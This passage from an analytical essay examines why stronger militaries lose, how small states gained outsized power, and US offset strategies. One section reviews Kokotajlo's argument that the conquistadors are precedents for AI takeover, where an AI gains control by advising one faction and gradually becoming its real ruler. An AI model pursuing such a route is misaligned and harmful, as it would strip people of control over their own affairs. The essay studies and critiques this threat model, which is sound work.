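Some of the results depend on how he coded the wars. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, which raises the weak side's share of victories. He found four combinations of strategies in Vietnam, and by his account the United States won two of them. He coded the whole war as one in which the two sides used opposite approaches, because he judged that the struggle between American conventional forces and guerrillas had decided it. That judgement is reasonable, but he already knew the outcome of the war when he made it.

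The missing cases probably bias the results the same way. Many colonial and civil wars left no record of the forces or strategies used, and the study covers only conflicts with an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. A revolt that a colonial garrison put down in a week would not appear in it.

### How armies use what they have

Well-equipped armies fail not only against guerrillas but also against other regular armies. Biddle, in *Military Power* (2004), explains the latter failures by force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its troops and weapons. By 1914, guns were so deadly that soldiers who advanced in a mass across open ground were likely to die. Successful armies learned to disperse and use cover. Some troops fired to keep the enemy's heads down while others moved, and infantry, tanks and artillery protected one another. Defenders arranged their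 positions in depth and kept reserves behind them.

Biddle calls this set of methods the modern system. An army that masters it can reduce the effect of an enemy's much better weapons. Without it, an army is fully exposed to enemy fire, and extra soldiers may only give the enemy more targets. The methods are hard to learn because they require small units to act on their own initiative, and some governments don't trust their soldiers enough to allow that.

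Operation Goodwood, a British attack near Caen, France, in July 1944, is one of his main examples. More than 4,500 Allied aircraft were in action on the first day, and according to HistoryNet, about 7,700 tons of bombs were dropped on the German lines. The British had 1,200 tanks against 330 German tanks and assault guns, according to another HistoryNet article. The attack completed the capture of Caen but did not achieve the breakthrough that some had expected (History of War, *Operation Goodwood, 18-20 July 1944*).

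The German defences extended beyond the five-mile maximum that British intelligence had estimated, and many of the guns on the ridge to the rear survived the bombing. The British tanks advanced in dense columns and outran their infantry and artillery, so they reached those guns with little support. The British had superior numbers and air power, but the Germans made better use of depth and reserves.

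Biddle also studied the German offensive of March 1918 and the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of his book *Military Power*, he chose battles that seemed to favour explanations based on numbers or technology. That makes them a harder test of his theory than favourable examples would be, though three battles are still very few. Kugler (2005), in another review, reads the theory as giving force employment as big a role as numbers and technology. This is easier to defend than the claim that numbers and technology hardly matter.

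### Beckley's rejoinder

Biddle reported that standard measures of capability predict military outcomes no better than a coin toss. Beckley attributes this to flawed measures rather than to resources being unimportant, since his own proxy for net resources predicts outcomes much better.

Arreguín-Toft's list of wars gives Beckley some support, because at least some of the upsets disappear once researchers take wealth into account. The list counts China as the stronger side in its defeats by Britain and France in 1856–60, by France in 1884–85 and by Japan in 1894–95, because China had far more people. Beckley's proxy correctly ranks Britain above China, although it still ranks China above Japan in 1894.

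Beckley's reply explains why large, poor states lost to smaller, richer ones, but not why rich countries lost to poorer opponents. By any sensible measure, the United States had more resources than North Vietnam, and France had more than the Algerian rebels. Biddle's theory does not explain the guerrilla victories either, because it covers battles for territory between substantial forces.

The two disagree less about conventional war than they seem to, because income per head, which is part of Beckley's proxy, may partly reflect skill. Biddle and Long found in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* that democracies owe their apparent success in war largely to better human capital, harmonious relations between soldiers and civilian leaders, and a Western cultural background. Rich countries tend to have more human capital, whatever their system of government.

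Goodwood suggests how both could be right. The Germans stopped a much richer opponent, but a week later American forces began their breakout from Normandy, and within a year Germany had surrendered. The poorer side can win a battle through skill, but the richer side can replace its losses and try again. If this is typical, force employment should explain more about single battles, and resources more about long wars. This pattern is hard to check for great powers, which have fought few long wars against each other in two centuries and no general war since 1945.

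### What a better planner could have changed

Some American failures in Vietnam seem to have come from poor skill. The army had trained to destroy a uniformed enemy with massive firepower. When it used the same methods against guerrillas, it killed civilians and drove villagers to the other side. In the north of South Vietnam, the Marines instead placed platoons in villages to fight alongside local volunteers. Arreguín-Toft judges this approach militarily effective but slow. A better planner might have adopted it everywhere in 1965.

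Even then, the gains would have been smaller in practice than in theory, because the enemy was also learning. After heavy losses in open battle, North Vietnamese units began to fight so close to the Americans that American artillery and aircraft could not fire without hitting their own troops. The North also shifted more of its effort to the guerrilla war.

Local knowledge is harder for a planner to supply. Soldiers who can't tell a guerrilla from a farmer need villagers to tell them, and villagers will do so only if they trust the soldiers to stay. The Marines learned some of this by living in the villages, and more careful analysis in Washington would not have produced it.

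Legitimacy was a deeper problem. The Strategic Hamlets programme moved villagers into fortified settlements to cut them off from the guerrillas. Corrupt officials embezzled the money and failed to deliver weapons, and many of the villagers became active supporters of the guerrillas. Even a better-designed programme would have needed honest officials to run it and a government that villagers wanted to defend.

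It is least clear what planning could have done about resolve. The United States bombed North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 to break its will. When the bombing failed, air force generals blamed how it was carried out, while McNamara concluded that bombing could not work against North Vietnam. The bombing never led the North's leaders to consider changing their aims, which supports McNamara's view. Arreguín-Toft argues that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, and that the North simply waited for them to leave. A good planner could have warned the American public to expect a long war, or advised the president to stay out, but neither would have made South Vietnam matter as much to Americans as it did to the North Vietnamese.

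### Ukraine as a check

All these theories predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so the war is a useful check on them. Russia had about 145 million people and 900,000 active troops, and Ukraine about 43 million people and 200,000 troops. On Arreguín-Toft's measure, the ratio was between 7 and 8, so Russia counts as the strong side.

Ukraine defended itself mainly with regular forces, so his theory predicts a quick and decisive Russian victory. But Russian troops withdrew from around Kyiv after about five weeks, and much of the Russian army was still fighting in Ukraine in late 2025. Russia also bombarded cities and power stations, which he would probably class as barbarism, and he expects a strong state that uses barbarism against a direct defence to lose. His theory therefore predicts either a Russian victory or a Russian defeat, depending on which part of the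 war an analyst considers decisive.

Force employment explains the fighting in Ukraine better. Near Kyiv in 2022, Russian armoured columns kept to the roads with too little infantry to protect them. When Ukraine attacked in the south with Western tanks a year later, the Russian army, which had attacked badly, defended effectively with deep minefields and trenches. Ukraine made little progress, much as the British had struggled against deep defences at Goodwood.

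The argument from stakes only partly fits the war in Ukraine. Ukraine was fighting for survival and mobilised accordingly, while Russia put off calling up reservists until September 2022, and hundreds of thousands of Russians then left the country. But despite enormous casualties, the Russian government had not tired of the war by the end of 2025. Its leaders may see Ukraine the way Soviet leaders saw Czechoslovakia.

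Russia was far stronger than Ukraine by Beckley's proxy, with an economy about nine times as large before the invasion and more than twice the income per head. But Ukraine's Western supporters had a combined economy far larger than Russia's, and gave Ukraine a small fraction of it in money and weapons. How much of their wealth to count on Ukraine's side depends on how much they care about the result.

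## Case histories of small states and expeditions that gained outsized power

Ukraine fought a much larger country with other countries' money and weapons. Most small states that became unusually powerful had outside help too, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from their own skill. The usual examples of such states are the Dutch Republic, Prussia, Israel and Singapore. Writers on AI more often cite the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru and the Portuguese capture of ports around the Indian Ocean, in which a few hundred or a few thousand people took control of much larger societies.

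### The Dutch Republic

The Dutch provinces that rebelled against Spain in the 1560s became a state of barely two million people, while Castile, the core of the Spanish monarchy, had more than seven million. Brandon (2018), in *The Armed Forces*, counts nine land battles between 1568 and 1581, of which Spain's troops won eight. But by the time Spain recognised Dutch independence in 1648, the Dutch had forts and trading posts from the Caribbean to Java.

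One reason was drill. In the 1590s Maurice of Nassau, who commanded the army, standardised its weapons and trained soldiers to fire in ranks. The front rank fired, then went to the back to reload while the next rank fired, so a unit could keep firing even though muskets were slow to reload. Soldiers could learn this only through constant practice, so the government had to keep them in service and pay them on time.

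It paid them largely with borrowed money. Holland, the richest province, cut the interest rate on its new long-term loans from 12 per cent in 1590 to 6.25 per cent in 1608, according to Gelderblom and Jonker (2011), in *Public Finance and Economic Growth*. In millions of guilders, the debt that 1 million a year in taxes could support therefore rose from

$$\frac{1}{0.12} \approx 8.3 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{1}{0.0625} = 16$$

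Tax revenue also grew, rising tenfold in Holland between 1580 and 1650, mainly because of duties on consumer goods (Gelderblom, *The Political Economy of the Dutch Republic*). Many lenders belonged to the merchant elite that ran Holland's cities, and the cities decided how to spend the money, which made repayment more likely.

Between 1599 and 1603, forced loans made up about half of Holland's borrowing because merchants could earn more in trade than by lending. Gelderblom and Jonker conclude that cheap credit required both good institutions and people with savings to lend. Much of those savings came from shipping, which the navy protected with convoys funded by customs duties.

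The Dutch also had help and luck. An English loan helped Holland through the 1580s, and the defeat of the Spanish Armada in 1588 relieved the pressure. Philip II of Spain then sent much of his army in the Netherlands to intervene in France. Rivers protected the core provinces. But Dutch farmers could not grow enough grain for the population, as *The Dutch Economy in the Golden Age* notes, so the country depended on open sea routes.

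Larger states gradually adopted similar methods. In 1672 French and German troops overran most of the Dutch Republic while England attacked at sea. The Republic recovered, and by 1700 its army had grown to about 94,000 men, up from 35,000 a century earlier, but Brandon notes that its people paid the heaviest taxes per head. The War of the Spanish Succession, which ended in 1714, left the Republic nearly bankrupt, and French troops conquered it in 1795.

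### Prussia

Prussia had less commerce and relied more on administration. In 1740 it had a little over two million people and an army of about 80,000, one of the largest in Europe. Officials managed the king's estates and collected taxes efficiently enough to support this army with little borrowing. Under the canton system of 1733, each regiment drew recruits from its own district, trained them and sent them home to farm for most of the year. Prussia could therefore keep a large trained army while losing less farm labour than if its recruits had served full-time.

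In the Seven Years' War (1756–63), Frederick II fought Austria, France and Russia, which together had at least 60 million people to Prussia's roughly 4 million. His enemies coordinated poorly and Britain paid him a large subsidy, but by the end of 1761 he was close to defeat. Then the Russian empress Elizabeth died, and her successor, who admired Frederick, made peace. If she had lived another year, historians might now cite Prussia as a small state that overreached.

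Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army within weeks in 1806, and Prussia lost about half its territory. In response, reformers developed the general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in peacetime and advised commanders during them. In the 1866 war against Austria, the staff brought troops to the front on five railway lines, while Austria had one. Prussia won the decisive battle within three weeks. It also had a faster-firing rifle and an Italian ally that tied down part of the Austrian army, and France stayed out of the war.

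Good planning was not enough against a large coalition that held together. In 1914 the German Empire, which Prussia had created in 1871, had the most admired general staff in Europe, but it lost a long war to opponents who had more people, money and food.

### Israel and Singapore

Israel had about 2.7 million people in 1967, while Egypt, Syria and Jordan had nearly 40 million. But Israel could call up its trained reservists within two or three days, which gave it roughly as many soldiers as its neighbours had deployed against it. On 5 June its aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Israeli crews could refuel and rearm a jet in about ten minutes, so each aircraft flew several missions that day.

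Comparing populations alone exaggerates Israel's disadvantage. Israel's income per head was several times Egypt's, so it would be the stronger of the two by Beckley's measure of net resources. Israel had also bought its best jets from France, and it later relied on American arms, including an emergency airlift during the 1973 war. It needs short wars because its reservists leave their jobs to fight.

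Despite its military superiority, Israel has not been able to impose a lasting political settlement on the Palestinians. It withdrew from southern Lebanon in 2000 after 18 years of fighting there. In October 2023 Hamas fighters broke through a closely monitored border fence and led an attack that killed about 1,200 people.

Singapore had 1.9 million people when it became independent in 1965. Indonesia, whose agents had been planting bombs there, had about 100 million. Singapore's government attracted foreign firms with reliable courts, little corruption and an efficient port on one of the world's busiest straits. It spent part of the proceeds on a conscript army, which Israeli advisers helped to design. Its leaders compared the country to a poisonous shrimp, meaning that a larger country might conquer it but would be badly hurt in doing so.

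Nobody has attacked Singapore since, but this is weak evidence that deterrence worked. Indonesia ended its campaign in 1966, before Singapore had much of an army and while British forces were still defending the island. Singapore's trade is worth about three times its GDP, so it depends on sea lanes it could not keep open alone. On the Lowy index, it has more influence than its resources predict, but it gets much of this by being useful to larger countries, and it can rarely make them do things they oppose.

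### The conquistadors as precedents for AI

Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, makes the main case for using the conquistadors as precedents. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of about 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor, Atahualpa. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand Portuguese soldiers when he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

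Kokotajlo thinks better technology was only part of the reason the invaders won. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He suggests that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of conquest. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been capturing African ports for about a century.

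Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over without miraculous weapons or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. It could advise one group of people in a conflict with others and gradually become the real ruler. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings more allies for the next battle. This is an alternative to the view that an AI would need more strength than the rest of the world combined. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

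### Who conquered Mexico

By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés began the final siege of Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. He had at least 80 allies for every Spaniard, and the two sides may have been about equal in size. The conquest is therefore some evidence that a small group can come to lead a large coalition and then rule its members, but poor evidence that 1,000 people can defeat an empire alone.

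Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that the Aztecs had never conquered, was the Spaniards' most important ally. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (2021), an essay for Oxford University Press, that it contributed tens of thousands of experienced warriors as well as food, refuge and local knowledge. Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' divisions and came out on top. In 1521 Tlaxcala's leaders could reasonably have thought they had done something similar by using the newcomers to destroy their main enemy.

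An earlier defeat shows how much the allies mattered. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. He had at least as many Spaniards then as he did in the final siege a year later, and was just as skilled at diplomacy, but he had only thousands of native allies. The allies were not the only difference, because by the final siege he also had 13 boats to control the lake around the city.

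Cortés's allies misjudged what would follow the conquest. Carballo says that Mesoamerican empires usually taxed the cities they conquered without directly controlling their politics, religion or economy. Tlaxcala expected something similar from Spain, and it did keep some autonomy for the rest of the century. The mistake supports Kokotajlo's point that local people often misread the conquistadors. But it did not require much cunning from Cortés, because his allies had never encountered the political system he came from.

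### Smallpox

Kokotajlo thinks disease had fairly little to do with Cortés's victory, because smallpox arrived after the expedition was well under way and killed people on both sides. Historians disagree about how much it mattered. EBSCO's *Aztec Empire smallpox epidemic* notes that Cortés gave the disease little weight, while Aztec chronicles emphasise it.

Smallpox struck both sides but could still have helped Cortés. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) describes how the disease reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520 and killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, after he had ruled for about 80 days. New Aztec rulers normally raided subject towns to secure their loyalty. Cuitlahuac's young successor had no time to do this, and Cortés won the towns over one by one, often through negotiation.

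Smallpox also killed the rulers of friendly towns. Cortés told the Spanish king that the townspeople wanted him to choose replacements, which would have increased his influence each time a ruler died. He may have exaggerated, because he was justifying appointments he had no authority to make. He was also lucky that the Tlaxcalan leader who persuaded his people to stay loyal after the defeat of June 1520 did not die of smallpox until he had done so.

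Nobody knows how many people the epidemic killed. The historian Francis Brooks called it mild. McCaa rejects this, but also thinks the often repeated figure of half the population is too high. One Spanish soldier testified that more than a quarter of the native people died and that this hastened the end of the fighting.

### Peru

Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Many peoples the Incas had conquered were ready to change sides, including the Cañari and Chachapoya, who had suffered Atahualpa's reprisals. Bravo Guerreira (2003), in *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España*, cites a chronicler who reported that 3,000 native warriors accompanied the Spanish captain Alonso de Alvarado in one campaign.

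Other figures are much lower. According to HistoryNet, when the Incas besieged Cuzco in 1536, its defenders were 196 Spaniards, some 500 Cañari and Chachapoya allies, and a few slaves and others. The Incas also attacked Lima that year. Pringle's *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army* (2010) reports that in skeletons from cemeteries near Lima, most of the skull injuries from around the time of death probably came from native weapons. This suggests that native allies did much of the killing, although World Archaeology's *Incas under fire* notes that Spaniards might have borrowed the weapons.

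The Spaniards sometimes handled diplomacy badly. On the march to Cuzco, a local chief sent two envoys to offer them 300 warriors. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains, suspected the envoys without good reason, tortured them and sent them back mutilated. Bravo Guerreira thinks this helps explain why later towns on the route were more hostile.

The Incas also learned to counter cavalry by setting traps for horses, flooding fields and choosing battlegrounds that riders could not reach. During the uprising of 1536, they wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Spain did not complete the conquest until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

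### The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean

Kokotajlo includes Albuquerque partly because neither plague nor civil war explains his success. Portugal had about 1.5 million people, and its opponents knew how to use cannon. Scammell (1980) argues in *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia* that Europeans succeeded mainly by exploiting local conflicts and recruiting local help, which fits Kokotajlo's account of conquest as diplomacy. At Goa, for example, Albuquerque employed mercenaries, war elephants and dancing girls.

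But Albuquerque conquered much less than Cortés or Pizarro. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed his plan to control Indian Ocean trade by 1513. But that year he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, so rival merchants could keep sending spices through the Red Sea. According to a review of *The First World Empire* in *Resenha Crítica*, any military advantage the Portuguese had on land was too small for them to take and hold large territories in western India.

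Strong Asian states often had little reason to fight the Portuguese. Sharman's *Myths of military revolution* (2018) attributes early European expansion to local allies and especially to European deference towards powerful non-Western states. According to the publisher's summary of his later book, *Empires of the Weak* (2019), land-based powers were also largely indifferent to war and trade at sea. The Portuguese mostly took what the strongest states around them did not much want. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a small group, human or artificial, could take what powerful states would fight to keep.

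### Failures and how often success happens

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his examples. Three men from the same small region conquered separate places within a few decades, which he thinks is too much to be a coincidence. He had not heard of Albuquerque when he started writing, but he predicted that a third example would exist and then found him.

Kokotajlo's prediction makes it less likely that Cortés and Pizarro were just lucky. But he was looking for another success, and a search for failures would have been a better test. When asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar.

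The failures are more informative. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men inland from the Florida coast in 1528, and only four of them are known to have survived. The Spaniards took decades to subdue most of the Maya in Yucatán. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept much of their land for three centuries. Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522.

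Soto is the closest comparison. After making his fortune in Peru, he landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men, more than three times as many as Pizarro had brought to the Inca empire. He had horses, steel weapons and years of experience. He died on the Mississippi three years later, and about half his men eventually reached Mexico, having conquered nothing. The region had no empire whose ruler he could capture and use to command millions of people. Kokotajlo says the Americas had no other empires like those of the Aztecs and Incas. If so, the conquests show that a small group can take over a centralised state with discontented subjects, which is a narrower lesson than the one Kokotajlo draws.

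Lists of successful small states also leave out failures. In 1938 Czechoslovakia had a well-equipped army, a large arms industry and an alliance with France. France and Britain agreed to let Germany take Czechoslovakia's fortified borderlands, and within six months Germany occupied most of the Czech lands almost without a fight. The Boer republics in southern Africa had excellent marksmen and modern rifles, and they inflicted humiliating defeats on the British army in late 1899. Britain then sent more troops and conquered both republics by 1902.

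A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose there are 100 well-run small states and 100 badly run ones, and 10 of the well-run states but only 2 of the others gain outsized power. The share of successful states that were well run is

$$\frac{10}{10+2} \approx 83\%$$

but only 10 per cent of the well-run states succeeded. A list of successes could make good organisation look like a nearly reliable route to power, when nine well-run states in ten got nowhere.

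Even one success is enough to prove that an outcome is possible. Cortés shows that a group of 500 can end up ruling millions, so a small starting size cannot rule out a takeover. The cases also suggest how small groups grow, which is mostly by gaining the use of other people's resources: the savings of Dutch merchants, the labour of Prussian peasants, the armies of Tlaxcala. To learn how often this works, researchers would need to choose their cases without knowing the results. They could, for example, take every expedition that the Spanish crown licensed in the sixteenth century and record what became of each one. (Cortés would be a difficult entry, since his licence did not allow him to conquer anything.)

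## US offset strategies as attempts to turn technology into military advantage

Cortés had better weapons than the Aztecs, but he also needed tens of thousands of local allies. The three American offset strategies were attempts to use better weapons in place of extra soldiers or ships. The first began under President Eisenhower in 1953, the second in the mid-1970s and the third in 2014.

The strategies were numbered only later, and RAND's *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody in Eisenhower's time spoke of an offset. Officials who wanted a third offset told a neat story about two earlier successes because it helped them win support, although neither strategy had ever faced the Soviet attack it was designed to stop.

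### Nuclear weapons in place of soldiers

In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many ground troops as the United States and its main allies. Eisenhower thought tripling the Western forces would cripple the American economy, and the European allies could not or would not pay for many more troops. Eisenhower's New Look policy of October 1953 relied instead on the threat of "massive retaliatory damage". If Soviet leaders believed that an invasion would bring nuclear strikes on their own country, a smaller Western army would be enough to deter them.

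Nuclear weapons already existed, but the army had trouble reorganising around them. It redesigned its combat divisions for a nuclear battlefield. The new design gave each commander more units to control and relied on equipment the army did not yet have. By the early 1960s the army had gone back to more conventional divisions.

The Soviet army never attacked Western Europe, but as with Singapore, this is weak evidence that deterrence worked. The nuclear threat was clearly less useful in smaller conflicts. In 1954 the United States let France lose at Dien Bien Phu rather than use nuclear weapons, and in 1956 it did not stop Soviet troops from crushing the Hungarian revolt. The head of the navy, Admiral Robert Carney, had warned in 1955 that it would be "unsound" to shape all American forces around a single kind of war.

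The Soviet Union responded by building the same weapons. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, and as its arsenal grew, an American threat to start a nuclear war over a minor attack became harder to believe. President Kennedy replaced the New Look with Flexible Response, which called for forces that could also fight limited wars. Gentile and colleagues note that this flexibility made it easier for the United States to enter the Vietnam War gradually.

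After the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity, each side could still deter the other from an all-out attack, but the United States could no longer rely on nuclear weapons as a cheap substitute for a large army.

### How Assault Breaker linked sensors to missiles

In the mid-1970s, NATO was still outnumbered in tanks, and Soviet-made air defences threatened the aircraft it would use against enemy tanks. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1972 raid on a bridge in North Vietnam in which 16 American aircraft carried the bombs and 27 others protected them. In the 1973 Middle East war, Israel lost more than 100 combat aircraft in 18 days.

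William Perry, who ran Pentagon research from 1977 to 1981, wanted American forces to be able to see every important target on the battlefield, hit any target they could see and destroy any target they could hit. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tried to do all three at once in a project called Assault Breaker.

Soviet armies planned to attack in successive waves, with the later ones pouring through any gap that the first had opened. According to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, Assault Breaker's purpose was to "rip the heart" out of such an attack. It would destroy tanks in the later waves before they reached the front, in five steps:

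1. An aircraft flying well back from the front used radar to find vehicles deep in enemy territory.
2. A control centre combined the radar data with other intelligence and chose the targets.
3. A missile flew towards the targets, at first using only its own instruments to keep track of its position.
4. The aircraft followed both the missile and the tanks, which might have moved since the launch, and sent the missile corrections.
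5. Above the tanks, the missile released several small bombs called submunitions. Each had a heat or radar sensor for finding a tank.

A submunition could search a strip of ground 500 to 1,000 metres wide, so the missile only had to arrive in roughly the right place. Most of the parts already existed or were under development. Some people at DARPA doubted the project was advanced enough for their agency, because its main novelty was connecting the parts.

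### From a successful test to a partial force

DARPA approved Assault Breaker in 1978. In December 1982 a missile released five submunitions over five tanks in New Mexico, and all five hit. The test was easier than a battle because the tanks were parked and a ground radar substituted for the airborne one. Several earlier attempts had failed, and a rival type of submunition hit nothing in the final tests.

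It was harder to get the army and the air force to depend on each other, as the system required. The army would have to rely on air force planes to find its targets, and the air force would have to help army missiles attack targets that its own pilots wanted to bomb. The missiles also competed for money with new tanks and fighters. Under pressure from Congress, the two services began joint programmes in 1983, but they were soon developing separate missiles.

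The JSTARS radar aircraft and the army's ATACMS missile first saw combat in the 1991 Gulf War, 13 years after DARPA approved the project. Two JSTARS aircraft flew 49 missions while still in development, and the army fired 32 missiles. Those missiles carried warheads for softer targets, such as air defence sites, and could not do the anti-tank job the project was started for. The Pentagon cancelled the version with anti-tank submunitions in 2003, when JSTARS still could not correct a missile's course in flight.

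DARPA's *Assault Breaker* nevertheless credits the project with laying the foundation for several successful weapons. This is fair for the parts, but the services never fielded the complete system. DARPA was still pursuing the idea in 2019, when *DARPA advancing 'Assault Breaker II' to test technologies underpinning multi-domain operations* (Doubleday, 2019) reported on a new version aimed at Russia and China.

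Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, were developed faster. A Pentagon official suggested the idea in 1974. A Lockheed engineer then found a 1966 Soviet paper that showed how to calculate the radar reflections from certain shapes, and within six weeks the company had software that could do this for a whole aircraft. The air force saw little use for a slow plane that could fly only at night, but it agreed to help once officials promised not to take the money from its F-16 fighter. Perry supervised the project himself and planned to have the first operational plane, the F-117A, in four years.

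The contrast suggests that organisation slowed Assault Breaker more than technology did. The F-117A needed only one service and had a powerful sponsor, while Assault Breaker needed two services to change how they fought. But this is only one comparison, and fitting a sensor and a warhead into a small submunition was also a serious engineering problem.

Small drones had a similar history. DARPA told Congress in 1977 that they were ready for the services to adopt. The army kept adding requirements to its version until the cost had risen almost tenfold, and gave up on the drone in 1987. The navy got drones sooner by buying an Israeli model based on an earlier DARPA design.

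The US Army changed its doctrine in 1982, when it published AirLand Battle, which combined ground manoeuvres with air attacks on the waves of enemy forces behind the front. The doctrine relied mostly on proven technology, so commanders could train for it without waiting for all of Assault Breaker.

### What the 1991 Gulf War tested

Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army in 1991, and a coalition led by the United States defeated it within six weeks. Most experts had expected the coalition to win, but not with so few losses. About 795,000 coalition troops took part and roughly 240 died in action, or about one in 3,300. The main dispute is why so few died.

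Perry wrote soon afterwards that the war had shown a "revolutionary advance" in American capability. Admiral Bill Owens, later the second-highest-ranking American military officer, said that weapons developed since the late 1970s had made victory "inevitable". The performance of the F-117As supports this view, because they helped win early control of the air against the same type of Soviet defences that had caused much trouble in 1973.

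Others put more weight on Iraqi weakness. John Mueller complains in *The Perfect Enemy* that well-known accounts of the victory paid almost no attention to Iraqi morale. Many Iraqi soldiers deserted or surrendered with little resistance. The political scientist Daryl Press argues that the air campaign was less decisive than it looked, because Iraq's best divisions could still move to meet the ground attack. He thinks the coalition's ground forces were so much better that they would have won easily anyway.

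*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) argues that American losses in the 1991 Gulf War were low because skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. The Iraqis made many mistakes, such as preparing their defensive positions badly, and advanced weapons let skilled American crews punish those mistakes severely. Poor Iraqi morale cannot fully explain the low losses, because some elite Iraqi units stood and fought but still inflicted very few. The newest technology cannot fully explain them either, because American marines with older tanks also had few casualties.

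Biddle also cites simulations of 73 Easting, a tank battle. American losses rose sharply when analysts removed either the Iraqi errors or the Americans' best equipment. The simulations are useful because analysts cannot separate the two causes using the real war alone, since the coalition had both better weapons and better-trained troops almost everywhere. But the results depend on how realistically the simulations represent combat.

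The disagreement matters for predicting losses in other wars. If technology alone kept losses low, it should do so against any army with older weapons. If Biddle is right, a skilled opponent with the same weapons as Iraq would have killed many more coalition soldiers. Even if technology alone explains the low losses, the war was an easy test for the second offset, because the coalition had months to assemble its forces in Saudi Arabia without interference and fought in open desert against an army much weaker than the Soviet one.

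China's military studied the Gulf War closely. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) reports that the Chinese military mainly learned that the services need to fight together, and that it paid too little attention to the role of skill. Over the next two decades, China built guided missiles, sensors and air defences that could threaten American ships and aircraft far from its coast. In 2011 it tested a stealth fighter while the American defence secretary was visiting Beijing.

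### What the third offset funded

By 2014 Robert Work, the new deputy defence secretary, believed that China and Russia had caught up with the United States in guided weapons. The third offset was his attempt to regain the lead, mainly through AI and autonomous machines. Chuck Hagel, the defence secretary, announced it that November. Earlier offsets had relied mostly on technology that the Pentagon paid for, but CNA, an American research organisation, observed in 2017 that commercial firms were developing almost all the important technology for the third.

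The strategy received some funding. The budget of the Strategic Capabilities Office, which found new uses for existing weapons, rose from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. One of its projects adapted an anti-aircraft missile to attack ships. A new office in Silicon Valley, DIUx, offered technology firms contracts in about 60 days. It spent $1.5 million on a pair of small drones for navy commandos, one to blow open a door and the other to map the room behind it.

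Project Maven, which began in 2017, used AI to search drone video for intelligence about the Islamic State. It is the programme's best-known success, but it also showed the difficulty of depending on commercial firms. Google helped with the work but became reluctant to continue after its employees protested.

The armed services resisted larger changes because they feared that spending on new technology would leave them with fewer brigades, ships and squadrons. A retired naval officer told Gentile and colleagues that the navy agreed with the third offset's aims but could not redesign its fleet unless it was willing to "stop doing something". One of Work's aides said that only about a third of the people in the programme's main working group believed in it at the start.

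The programme also depended heavily on Work, who left in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired its senior panel only once, and the panel stopped meeting in mid-2018. Gentile and colleagues conclude that during its short life the third offset did not produce weapons that cancelled out Chinese and Russian gains. They still call it a success in another sense, because the 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted many of its ideas about AI and competition with China.

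That conclusion relies largely on interviews with people who ran the programme, and they had reason to see their own influence in the new strategy. Some of the change might have happened without them, since Chinese and Russian behaviour was already alarming other officials. A strategy document is also an early step in conversion and does not show that American forces could fight any better.

In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) thought it was not obvious that AI and autonomy would offset anything, or that the United States would keep an advantage in them. He argued that if they did work, the armed forces would need profound changes in organisation and doctrine to benefit.

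### Autonomous weapons from 2023 to 2026

The Pentagon tried again in August 2023 with Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described immense technological and personnel challenges. *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reported that the plan's future was unclear by early 2025. Press reports at the August 2025 deadline put deliveries in the hundreds.

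Outside government, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Offset X Evolved* (2025) proposed a new offset strategy for the age of AI, drawing partly on visits to the front in Ukraine. The group's president, Ylli Bajraktari, had been one of Work's aides.

Purchases have since grown. In June 2026 the air force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build its first drone wingmen, which will fly alongside piloted fighters. Six other companies are competing to write the software that flies them (Novelly, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, 2026). In September the Pentagon said it would buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a competition (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026).

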